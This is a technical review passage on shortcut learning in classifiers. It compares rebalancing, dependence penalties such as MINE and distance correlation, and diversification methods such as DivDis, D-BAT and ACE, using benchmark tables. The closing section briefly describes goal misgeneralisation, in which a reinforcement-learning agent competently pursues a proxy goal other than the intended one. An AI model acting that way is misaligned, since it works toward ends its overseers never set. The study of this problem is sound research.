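Rebalancing changes the training data so that the task label and shortcut label are no longer correlated, either by discarding images from the common combinations of the two labels or by drawing images from the rare combinations more often. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared both with more elaborate methods on four datasets of photographs and text. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination where it did worst. Averaged over the datasets, this was 73.5% for plain training, 78.8% after discarding data and 78.4% after drawing rare combinations more often. The best elaborate method, which keeps shifting weight to the combinations with the highest loss, reached 80.5% but took about seven times as long to train as discarding data.

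Idrissi and colleagues also found that shortcut labels were most valuable for choosing among trained models. When the validation data lacked these labels, average scores fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

A network may memorise rare images if they are drawn more often. In the digit data, training would use each rare image about 19 times as often as a common one. According to *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), making a network larger increased the error on the worst group when the training data were reweighted, but reduced it when common examples were discarded.

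Distance correlation replaces mutual information in the penalty with a quantity that needs no second network. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2008), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, designed it to be zero only when two vectors are independent, which ordinary correlation does not guarantee. For a batch of $N$ images, let $a_{ij}$ be the distance between the task features of images $i$ and $j$. Subtract the mean of row $i$ and the mean of column $j$ from each distance, then add the mean of the whole matrix. Call the result $A_{ij}$, and calculate $B_{ij}$ from the shortcut features in the same way. Then

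$$\mathrm{dCov}(z_y,z_c) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}, \qquad \mathrm{dCor}(z_y,z_c) = \frac{\mathrm{dCov}(z_y,z_c)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}(z_y,z_y)\,\mathrm{dCov}(z_c,z_c)}}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and is high when images that are far apart in one branch also tend to be far apart in the other. The feature with values −1, 0 and 1 has an ordinary correlation of zero with its square, but a distance correlation of 0.56. For the digit and thickness labels, the distance correlation is 0.90, so this penalty also conflicts with accurate prediction on the training data. *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (2024) had already used distance correlation to separate parts of a feature vector, and reports that when the relationship was nonlinear, only minimising distance correlation had an effect.

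Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two points are. If $u$ and $u'$ are independent draws from one distribution and $v$ and $v'$ from the other,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}\,[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(u,v)].$$

With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, this is zero exactly when the distributions are the same. Whether it measures dependence between two branches depends on which distributions it compares.

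### Digits and chest X-rays in 2024

Müller and colleagues compared MINE with rebalancing, distance correlation and the adversarial method of Ganin and Lempitsky. They used the digits with 95% agreement between class and thickness. The last column of the table shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered thickness from the task branch on balanced data, where 50% is chance level.

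| Digits, accuracy (%) | Like training | Balanced | Inverted | Thickness from task branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 98.2 | 86.4 | 79.3 | 69.8 |
| Rebalancing | – | 91.5 | 88.4 | 70.6 |
| Distance correlation | 98.4 | 91.2 | 87.1 | 57.8 |
| Adversary | 97.6 | 92.5 | 89.7 | 55.3 |
| MINE | 93.5 | 91.6 | 94.2 | 48.9 |

The medical task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. Patient sex was the shortcut. The researchers again selected training images so that the effusion and sex labels agreed in 95% of cases, with 10,400 images in each common combination and 546 in each rare one.

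| Chest X-rays | AUROC, like training | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, inverted | Sex from task branch (% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 98.5 | 80.5 | 45.8 | 76.5 |
| Rebalancing | – | 90.0 | 79.8 | 64.0 |
| Distance correlation | 98.3 | 83.0 | 53.4 | 75.7 |
| Adversary | 95.5 | 84.9 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| MINE | 93.8 | 92.4 | 87.7 | 56.4 |

MINE had the best inverted scores on both tasks. Plain training had an inverted AUROC below 50 on the X-rays, meaning the network ranked a healthy patient above a sick one more than half the time. But on data like the training set, MINE lost 4.7 points on both tasks, falling from 98.2% to 93.5% accuracy on the digits and from 98.5 to 93.8 AUROC on the X-rays. Much of the lost performance probably came from the shortcut, since the plain network did far worse once the correlation was gone. If the correlation continues in use, MINE would still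 lose those points.

The ranking between MINE and rebalancing is less certain. Müller and colleagues chose each model by its validation loss. The validation data for the penalties had the same correlation as the training data, so this may have favoured models that used the shortcut. For rebalancing, they resampled the data before splitting it into training and validation sets, so copies of a rare image could have ended up in both. A model could then have lowered its validation loss by memorising images. They also did not report how much the results varied between runs.

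### How much dependence remained

MINE's two branches were not independent on data like the training set, even though the nearest-neighbour classifier could not recover thickness from the task branch on balanced data. An independent task branch could classify at most about 55% of the digits in the training-like data correctly, and MINE's classified 93.5%.

The published accuracies also imply a minimum for the remaining dependence, which Müller and colleagues did not calculate. Let $\hat y$ be the digit class predicted from the task branch and $\hat c$ the thickness predicted from the shortcut branch. The two predictions form one of the common combinations unless at least one of three things happens: the digit prediction is wrong (6.5% of images), the thickness prediction is wrong (0.3%), or the image itself has a rare combination (5%). They therefore form a rare combination for at most $6.5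 + 0.3 + 5 = 11.8\%$ of images. If each prediction splits roughly evenly between its two values, then

$$I(z_y;z_c) \ge I(\hat y;\hat c) \ge \ln 2 - H(0.118) = 0.693 - 0.363 = 0.33 \text{ nats}.$$

The first inequality is the data-processing inequality. The two labels share 0.495 nats of mutual information, so the branches still shared at least two thirds of that amount.

The same reasoning applies to the X-rays. If no rule based on the task branch classifies more than 55% of the training distribution correctly, the true-positive rate of such a rule can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 10 percentage points at any threshold, which limits AUROC to 59.5. Even if the sex branch misclassified 7.6% of patients, as the nearest-neighbour classifier did on balanced data, but still classified about half of all patients as male, the accuracy ceiling would rise only to 62.6% and the AUROC limit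 to about 72, still below the 93.8 that MINE reached.

The penalty therefore improved the classifier without coming close to its stated target. The results look more like a solution where the task branch encodes only the digit class, which a moderate $\lambda$ can favour. Such a branch has the conditional independence that Funke and colleagues recommend, although the loss did not require it.

### Three datasets in 2026

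Müller and Berens repeated the comparison with more methods and a third dataset, cross-sectional scans of the retina in which the task is to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina. The artificial shortcut is a filter that suppresses a narrow band of spatial frequencies to simulate a difference in how the images were acquired. All three training sets had 95% agreement between the labels, and each branch had two features. The researchers trained every method on five different splits of the data and kept all of a patient's images in the same part of each split.

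The table gives AUROC on the inverted test sets, with standard deviations over the five splits. The last three columns again show how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered the shortcut from the task branch on balanced data. The adversarial method has only one set of features, so its figures are for that set.

| Method | Digits, AUROC | X-rays, AUROC | Retina, AUROC | Thickness (%) | Sex (%) | Filter (%) |
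|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88 ± 3 | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0 | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 | 84 | 67 | 80 |
| Adversary | 96 ± 1 | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 | 59 | 69 | 76 |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 96 ± 1 | 72 ± 9 | 92 ± 4 | 55 | 61 | 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1 | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 | 64 | 76 | 77 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 ± 0 | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
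| MINE | 98 ± 1 | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 97 ± 1 | 84 ± 3 | 97 ± 2 | 52 | 50 | 54 |
| MMD | 91 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 82 ± 3 | 72 | 82 | 88 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 ± 1 | 77 ± 3 | 93 ± 4 | 98 | 60 | 96 |

MINE's lead over rebalancing on the X-rays shrank from about eight points in 2024 to one in 2026, well within the variation between splits. On the retinal scans MINE was seven points ahead, but rebalancing's scores varied by nine. MINE's gain over plain training is far more certain, at 39 points on the X-rays. On the collection's own X-ray test set, where the researchers had not altered the link between disease and sex, rebalancing and MINE both scored 88 and plain training scored 79. The 2026 paper gives no scores on data like the training set, so its results don't show how much MINE lowers scores there.

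The two methods produced different features even where their scores were close. The nearest-neighbour classifier recovered sex from the task branch for 85% of patients after plain training, 67% after rebalancing and 52% after training with MINE. Whether this matters depends on how people use the features. On the digits, thickness was slightly easier to recover after rebalancing than after plain training (84% against 80%), yet AUROC on the inverted set rose from 88 to 97. The classifier on top of the branch had evidently learned to give thickness little weight.

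Such leftover information may therefore be harmless in a finished classifier. It becomes a risk if someone trains a new classifier on the same features with data in which sex again predicts the disease, or if the features should not reveal sex at all. In those cases, the nearest-neighbour results are a better reason than the AUROC scores to prefer MINE.

Rebalancing can greatly change the effect of a penalty. On the X-rays, the distance correlation penalty scored 49 alone, barely better than plain training, and 85 with rebalancing. The conflict between accurate and independent branches may explain the difference, since rebalancing removes the correlation that causes this conflict.

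But MINE also penalises marginal dependence and did well on the correlated data, so the conflict can't be the whole explanation. Longer training might have helped MINE, which ran for 132 epochs (passes through the data) on the X-rays, compared with 19 for distance correlation. MINE's gradient might also have helped, because it can grow as two continuous branches become more dependent, while distance correlation never exceeds 1. Müller and Berens did not test either possibility. They found that with distance correlation and rebalancing, the task features lay almost on a line, so the network used only one of the two available dimensions.

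### Why the MMD result says little about kernel measures

MMD separated the branches least well. Müller and Berens suggest this may be because kernel measures are sensitive to how the features are distributed. Their formula points to a simpler reason, since it compares the distribution of $z_y$ with that of $z_c$. This measures whether the two branches produce similar values overall, not whether one branch predicts the other.

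If both branches encode thickness in exactly the same way, their distributions are identical and the MMD is zero, even though the branches are completely dependent. The batch formula gives identical branches a value slightly below zero, so they score marginally better than independent ones. Two independent branches receive a penalty if their averages differ. Minimising the MMD therefore encourages the branches to resemble each other, and some results fit this. With MMD and rebalancing, the nearest-neighbour classifier recovered the filter on the retinal scans from either branch with 96% accuracy. It also recovered drusen from the shortcut branch with 80% accuracy, compared with 61% after plain training.

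A kernel measure of dependence has to compare matched pairs with independent ones, as MINE does. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, describe the standard version, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It is the MMD between the joint distribution of the two variables and the product of their separate distributions:

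$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y,z_c) = \mathrm{MMD}(P_{z_y z_c},\; P_{z_y}P_{z_c}).$$

Sejdinovic and colleagues also proved that distance covariance is HSIC with a particular choice of kernel. The benchmark tested distance covariance, so it included a kernel measure of dependence. Distance covariance combined with rebalancing was among the best methods on all three datasets.

### Correlation strength and computing cost

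On the digits, the remedies gained little until the labels agreed in more than 85% of the training images. On the retinal scans, gains also appeared only at high agreement, around 90% to 93%, and reached 40 to 50 points of AUROC at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. The lower scores suggest that effusion is harder to recognise than a digit, which may make the network more likely to use sex even when sex is a weaker clue. But the datasets also differ in other ways, and only the X-rays have a natural shortcut.

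MINE generally gave the largest gains on the X-rays, with or without rebalancing. The adversarial method got worse above 90% agreement but remained stable up to 98% when combined with rebalancing. On the digits at 98% agreement, distance correlation and MMD each gained about 10 points alone, while rebalancing gained 25 to 30, so the choice of method matters most when the shortcut is nearly perfect.

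MINE's disadvantage is its computing cost. Müller and Berens report the time until each method converged on the same type of graphics processor.

| Minutes to convergence | Digits | X-rays | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Adversary | 10 | 19 | 11 |
| Distance correlation | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| MINE | 501 | 52 | 76 |
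| MINE + rebalancing | 103 | 23 | 63 |

On the digits, MINE took more than eight hours for a task that rebalancing finished in a minute. The difference was smaller on the medical images, but MINE still took 26 times as long as rebalancing on the X-rays. Most of the extra time comes from training the critic. Distance correlation with rebalancing matched MINE's score of 85 in 3 minutes instead of 52, which makes it the better choice for most uses, especially since finding a good $\lambda$ requires many training runs.

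### Several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut can lead a network to use another. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended the two-branch model to $n$ known shortcuts. It divides the feature vector into $n+1$ equal parts, one for the task and one for each shortcut. A single MINE critic estimates the mutual information between the task part and all the shortcut parts together, so adding shortcuts doesn't require more critics.

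The loss contains a cross-entropy for each label, and easy labels can dominate it. Fay and colleagues therefore rescale each cross-entropy during training. If $L_i$ is the current loss for label $i$ and $\bar L$ the average over all labels, its weight is

$$\gamma_i = \left(\frac{L_i}{\bar L}\right)^{\alpha_i}.$$

A label that the network predicts worse than average gets a weight above 1. Suppose the task has a loss of 0.6 and each of two shortcuts has a loss of 0.1. With the starting exponents from the brain-scan experiment, 0.3 for the task and 0.8 for the shortcuts, the weights are 1.28 for the task and 0.46 for each shortcut. The task's exponent rises gradually during training. A small attention module also learns how much weight to give each shortcut part before that part reaches its classifier.

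In the brain-scan experiment, the task was to predict whether a person was under 51 or over 57, with sex and source study as shortcuts. In the first X-ray experiment, the task was to detect pleural effusion, with sex and age as shortcuts. For each task label, 90% of the training images had that label's usual value of each shortcut. The second X-ray experiment created a correlation only between sex and the task label, but the penalty also covered age and the presence of other lung diseases, which kept their natural distributions. The table gives accuracy on inverted and balanced test sets. "MINE, one shortcut" is the earlier model, with accuracy averaged over separate versions for each shortcut.

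| Accuracy (%) | Brain, inverted | Brain, balanced | X-rays 1, inverted | X-rays 1, balanced | X-rays 2, inverted | X-rays 2, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 27.2 | 70.2 | 42.6 | 64.0 | 57.4 | 71.5 |
| Distance correlation | 41.7 | 73.4 | 42.2 | 69.0 | 54.9 | 70.9 |
| MINE, one shortcut | 45.7 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 71.4 | – | – |
| Rebalancing | 81.9 | 87.3 | 70.3 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
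| MIMM-X | 82.8 | 82.6 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 70.2 | 72.9 |

On the inverted sets, MIMM-X and rebalancing scored far higher than the other methods and almost the same as each other. The difference between 82.8% and 81.9% is about five of the 538 brain scans, and the difference between 70.4% and 70.3% is about three of the 2,692 X-rays. With 538 images, chance alone would give each score a standard error of about 1.7 points, and Fay and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between training runs. On the balanced brain scans, which are more numerous, rebalancing scored 4.7 points higher than MIMM-X. The paper's conclusion that MIMM-X generalises best therefore rests on its smaller drop from validation to inverted data, which is partly due to its lower validation score (84.2% against 91.8%).

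Rebalancing also removed the shortcuts from the task features as effectively as MIMM-X did, unlike in the two Müller benchmarks. Sex and source study could each be predicted from the brain features with 70% accuracy after plain training and 48% after rebalancing, compared with 52% and 50% after training with MIMM-X. The accuracies for the single-shortcut model were 40% and 41%, but its features still contained shortcut information, because reversing those predictions would make about 60% of them correct.

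The method depended heavily on the rescaled losses. With neither rescaling nor attention, accuracy on the brain scans fell to 46.3% on data like the training set, 53.5% on the balanced set and 54.0% on the inverted set, all close to guessing. Rescaling alone raised accuracy on the inverted set to 74.2%. Attention alone gave 33.2% on the inverted set and 94.2% on data like the training set, so the network was again using the shortcuts.

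A large $\lambda$ should cause the collapse, and this experiment used $\lambda = 1.5$. If a task branch predicts age correctly for 87% of the images, with errors at random, and a single shortcut matches age for 90% of them, the cross-entropy is 0.386 and the penalty is 1.5 times 0.187 nats, for a total loss of 0.667. A branch that carries no information has a loss of 0.693, so learning about age barely lowers the loss, and a second shortcut can only add to the penalty. If the cross-entropy for age had a weight of 1.28, learning about age would lower the loss by 0.11 instead of 0.03. This calculation shows how rescaling could prevent the collapse, though it does not describe the actual network.

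### What a tie with rebalancing means

Rebalancing and the MINE penalty both use the shortcut label of each training image. If they reach the same accuracy on shifted data, it makes more sense to start with rebalancing, because it needs no critic and no choice of $\lambda$. Evidence in favor of MINE would then have to come from cases where rebalancing is impossible or insufficient.

Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing enlarged their training set by 224.3%, which increases the computation needed. The increase results from how they rebalanced. Discarding images from the common combinations makes the training set smaller, and Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying that first, partly for its speed. However, it wastes data, and would leave 1,952 of the 19,504 digit images. MIMM-X also requires extra computation, since the critic in the brain-scan experiment received five updates for every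 encoder update.

A better argument against rebalancing is that it has to repeat rare images more often as the number of shortcuts grows. With two-valued labels, one shortcut produces four combinations of task and shortcut labels, and three shortcuts produce sixteen. If each of three shortcuts independently matched the task label 90% of the time, only one image in 1,000 would have no shortcut that matched. A fully rebalanced sample would have to repeat that image about 729 times as often as an image where all three matched. The MINE penalty avoids this repetition, but its critic also has to learn from the same few images. In the second X-ray experiment, where the penalty covered three shortcuts, MIMM-X led rebalancing by only 0.8 points on the inverted set and 1.5 on the balanced one.

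Rebalancing is impossible when some combinations of label and shortcut never occur. One training set in the face data of Kim and colleagues contained no older women or younger men, yet the MINE penalty of Ragonesi and colleagues still improved accuracy on the reversed data by about four points. The two-branch penalty could also use images without a shortcut label, because the critic needs only their features, whereas rebalancing cannot assign them to a combination. None of these three benchmarks included either situation.

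The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Fay co-wrote the brain-scan papers, the 2024 benchmark and MIMM-X, and Müller and Berens co-wrote both benchmarks. All three comparisons with rebalancing use X-rays from CheXpert, and rebalancing is a strong competitor in each. The researchers who developed the MINE models had no obvious reason to favour rebalancing, so this finding is more credible than the small differences in MINE's favour.

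Neither the penalty nor rebalancing protects against an unlabeled shortcut. When the penalty covered only one of the two shortcuts in the brain scans, accuracy on the inverted set was 45.7%, worse than guessing. Rebalancing for sex alone would also have left the correlation between age and source study in the training data.

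## From 2022: penalising dependence when the shortcut has no label

Most versions of the penalty so far rely on someone annotating the shortcut in each training image. Without these annotations, the cross-entropy for $c$ drops out of the two-branch objective, and the encoder can leave the shortcut branch empty. Training both branches to predict the task label prevents this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(y;z_1) + \mathrm{CE}(y;z_2) + \lambda\, I(z_1;z_2).$$

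But swapping the branches leaves this loss unchanged, so the loss can't identify which one is the task branch. Putting digit shape in $z_1$ and thickness in $z_2$, for example, gives the same loss as the reverse. If thickness agrees with digit class in only 95% of the training images, the other 5% are still evidence for using shape. But when the agreement is complete, shape and thickness both predict every label, and more images of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

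The penalty also conflicts with fitting the labels more severely than before. By the data-processing inequality, two branches that both predict $y$ perfectly must share at least $H(y) = 0.693$ nats of mutual information on the training data. The penalty therefore has to act on other data, where the two features do not always agree.

### Independent predictions on unlabelled images

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed such a method, which they call DivDis. It uses a labelled training set and a set of unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the model. One network feeds several classifier heads, usually two. Each head learns to predict the training labels, while the penalty makes the heads' predictions independent on the unlabelled images. With $\hat y_i$ for the prediction of head $i$, the loss is

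$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}(y;\hat y_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The last term compares each class's frequency in a head's predictions with an expected frequency, usually that class's frequency in the training labels. Without this term, a head could become independent of any other head by predicting "low" for every unlabelled image.

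This penalty needs no MINE critic. For two classes, a pair of predictions has only four possible values, and the network outputs their probabilities. If head $i$ gives class $a$ the probability $p_i(a\mid x)$, then a batch of $B$ unlabelled images gives

$$P_{ij}(a,b) = \frac1B\sum_x p_i(a\mid x)\,p_j(b\mid x), \qquad P_i(a) = \frac1B\sum_x p_i(a\mid x),$$

$$I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) = \sum_{a,b} P_{ij}(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P_{ij}(a,b)}{P_i(a)\,P_j(b)}.$$

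Standard software can differentiate this directly, and Lee and colleagues implement it in a few lines of code. A training step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one because it processes two batches.

Suppose the unlabelled digits contain all four combinations of class and thickness equally often.

| Unlabelled group | Thickness head | Digit-class head | Reversed thickness head |
|---|---|---|---|
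| Thin, low digit | low | low | high |
| Thin, high digit | low | high | high |
| Thick, low digit | high | low | low |
| Thick, high digit | high | high | low |

Two identical thickness heads both predict "low" for half the images and "high" for the other half. Independent heads would produce each of these pairs a quarter of the time, so the penalty is $\tfrac12\ln 2 + \tfrac12\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. For a thickness head and a digit-class head, each of the four pairs of predictions occurs a quarter of the time, and the penalty is zero. The reversed head, which always predicts the opposite of the thickness head, also incurs a penalty of 0.693 nats. Lee and colleagues chose independence because such a head still uses the same feature.

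Heads can also lower the penalty by becoming less certain. If two heads follow the same thickness rule, lowering the probability they give their chosen class from 1 to 0.9 reduces the penalty from 0.693 to 0.222 nats. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty and the class-frequency term are both zero. Only the cross-entropy on the labelled images discourages this uncertainty, and its effect on the unlabelled images depends on how closely they resemble the labelled ones.

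### Choosing a head

The DivDis loss is still symmetric between the heads, so choosing one takes extra information. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head with the highest accuracy on them. When two heads disagree about an image in a two-class task, exactly one is right, so a single label can decide between a perfect shape head and a perfect thickness head.

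Randomly chosen images are less informative, because the heads agree on many of them. For $N$ heads, Lee and colleagues proved that

$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to find the best head with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is its lead in accuracy over the next best. With two heads, a lead of 50 points and 95% confidence, that is 36 labels. A person could also choose without new labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on.

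### Results when label and shortcut always agree

To test the method, Lee and colleagues removed every labelled training example in which the shortcut disagreed with the label. The unlabelled data still contained every combination of label and shortcut. They used six tasks. One was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite photographs with water or land behind the bird, and four used pairs of attributes from the CelebA faces. The sixth was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with negation words such as "never" as the shortcut for contradiction. The table gives each method's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where it did worst. Group DRO, an existing method, gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

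| Task | Shortcut | Plain training (%) | Group DRO (%) | DivDis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | Background | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 47.1 ± 8.9 | 82.4 ± 1.9 |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 ± 5.8 | 59.3 ± 2.6 | 85.6 ± 1.1 |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1 ± 2.6 | 61.3 ± 2.3 | 68.5 ± 1.7 |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 ± 2.6 | 83.7 ± 0.8 | 67.1 ± 1.9 |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0 ± 1.4 | 21.7 ± 1.5 | 73.5 ± 2.6 |
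| Sentence pairs | Negation words | 22.8 ± 2.5 | 39.8 ± 1.4 | 71.5 ± 2.5 |

DivDis did best on five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin, but it had unlabelled images and 16 extra labels that the other two methods did not use. Two other comparisons are fairer. When Lee and colleagues trained two bird classifiers without the penalty and chose between them as DivDis does, the worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. DivDis with four extra labels also outperformed two methods that trained on 128.

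The advantage mostly disappears when the training data contain some images that break the correlation. On the original bird data, DivDis reached 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for a method that retrains with extra weight on the images a first network got wrong. On the original face data, DivDis reached 55.0% and the retraining method 81.1%. Those results required group labels for tuning. When Lee and colleagues tuned by average accuracy instead, DivDis was ahead on both datasets.

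The chest X-ray test used a natural shortcut. Many images of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. DivDis slightly raised AUROC among patients without a drain, from 71.7 to 73.7. Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled images so that half of them showed a drain, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

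The problem is harder when there is more than one shortcut. In one experiment, each image had four parts, and each part predicted the label perfectly in training. Four heads recovered the handwritten digit with 99.4% accuracy but the CIFAR-10 object with only 53.4% (guessing gives 50%). A classifier trained to recognise the object reached 68.7%.

### D-BAT: disagreement instead of independence

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at the same time, called D-BAT. They train one classifier normally, then train another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled image is

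$$-\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities from the two classifiers. If both give the same class a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If they give 0.9 to opposite classes, it is 0.20.

Independence and disagreement each favour the intended feature, but on different unlabelled data. Suppose all low digits in training were thin and all high digits were thick, and one classifier uses thickness. The table compares two candidates for the other classifier.

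| Other classifier uses | Mutual information, all four groups | Mutual information, unseen groups only | Agreement, all four groups | Agreement, unseen groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 0.693 | 0.693 | 100% | 100% |
| Digit class | 0 | 0.693 | 50% | 0% |

DivDis finds digit class when all four groups are equally common in the unlabelled set. If that set contains only thick low digits and thin high ones, the digit-class head always disagrees with the thickness head, so the mutual information penalty is at its maximum. D-BAT works best on these data. Pagliardini and colleagues proved that D-BAT's objective finds the other feature in a simple model with two binary features, provided the unlabelled data contain only feature combinations absent from the training data.

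They also argue that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure", because in a two-dimensional example it selects a diagonal boundary instead of the correct vertical one. However, they drew their unlabelled points only from the two regions missing from training, while the original DivDis experiment used all four. With all four, the horizontal and vertical classifiers are independent, so the objection is about the choice of unlabelled data.

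Their other objection is that estimating mutual information requires most of the dataset, while D-BAT's penalty is a sum over single images. This is not a serious problem with two classes, where a batch of 64 would give an average estimate of about 0.008 nats for two independent heads with confident, balanced predictions, instead of the true value of zero. Office-Home, a collection of photographs and drawings of everyday objects, has 65 classes, so the table of predictions has 4,225 cells and the objection is much stronger.

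D-BAT also worked when label and shortcut agreed completely. Trained on digits whose colour always matched their class, it raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 12.3% to 90.2%. Another test joined a 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, with the vehicle as the intended feature. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed other objects, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that a network may learn to recognise the unlabelled images and disagree only on those, without using a new feature for the task. DivDis can fail in the same way.

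### Sensitivity to the unlabelled data and the network

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested both methods while varying how often the shortcut agreed with the true label in the unlabelled data. On the digit and vehicle images, DivDis did best at 50% agreement and D-BAT at 0%, as expected from the table above. As agreement moved away from each method's best rate, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Changing the penalty weight or adding hypotheses did not recover the lost accuracy.

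They also prove that, for linear classifiers in two dimensions, D-BAT arrives at the exact opposite of the shortcut rule at 50% agreement. That classifier would get every training example wrong, so the result describes the direction in which the disagreement term pushes the classifier, not a solution that also fits the labels.

The choice of network mattered almost as much. Benoit and colleagues tried several architectures and pretraining methods on the bird and Office-Home data, and always scored the better of two hypotheses. The second-best network was 10 to 20 points behind the best, and no network was best on both datasets. On the bird data, DivDis using its second-best network had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five.

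Diversity alone does not ensure that any of the classifiers is accurate. Suppose four unlabelled images have true labels 1111. The seven labellings 0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001 and 0110 agree with each other on at most half the images, so they are as diverse as DivDis requires, yet none gets more than half the images right. A flexible network can represent all of them. The methods succeed only because training is more likely to produce some labellings than others, and which ones it produces depends on the network. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled images. D-BAT's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 55.4% with a simple fully connected network, but rose from 56.7% to 77.0% with a ResNet-18.

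### Setting the amount of disagreement

Benoit and colleagues suggested choosing the penalty to suit the unlabelled data. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach, in which the user sets a minimum share of unlabelled images on which the features disagree. The following example uses two heads, 1,000 images and a minimum of 10%.

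1. For every image, multiply the probability that head 1 gives to "low" by the probability that head 2 gives to "high".
2. Take the 50 images with the highest product, and train head 1 to predict "low" and head 2 to predict "high" on them.
3. Do the same for the opposite pair of predictions, with another 50 images.
4. Repeat these steps throughout training, while raising the share gradually from zero to 10%.

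The remaining 900 images add nothing to this part of the loss, so two correct heads can reach zero loss whenever the features disagree on at least 50 images in each direction. Under DivDis, correct heads that disagree on 10% of balanced images share 0.368 nats of mutual information, so the penalty pushes them away from the right answer. Funke and colleagues identified the same conflict for labelled shortcuts, but here it arises in the unlabelled data. ACE also trains the heads towards definite predictions, which prevents them from lowering the loss by becoming less certain.

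Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets with complete correlation, varying the true disagreement rate from 10% to 100%. With its minimum set to 10%, ACE was the best method at a true rate of 10%, but it lost accuracy as the rate rose. With the minimum set to 50%, it was best from 50% upwards and did poorly below that. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE still relies on an assumption about the unlabelled data, but users can adjust it, and ACE's loss on held-out images can help them choose the setting. The researchers used test labels to match heads to features, so the scores measure whether the heads found both features, not whether a user would choose the right one.

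Other researchers have tried to avoid collecting unlabelled data. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) generates the images with a diffusion model and reports diversity on par with methods that use additional data. According to the later *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, a diffusion model can produce new combinations of features at certain stages of training, even if the features are correlated in all its training images. Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, instead make classifiers disagree on difficult training images, which let them use ImageNet but cannot separate two features that agree on every training image.

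Disagreement between heads can also help detect unfamiliar inputs, without anyone having to choose a head. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains the heads to agree on clean satellite or aerial images and to disagree on blurred ones. This training does not remedy shortcuts, because blurring creates no new combinations of label and shortcut.

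### When an agent learns an unintended goal

The same ambiguity occurs in reinforcement learning. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes this to a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) treats shortcuts in image classification as another case of goal misgeneralisation.

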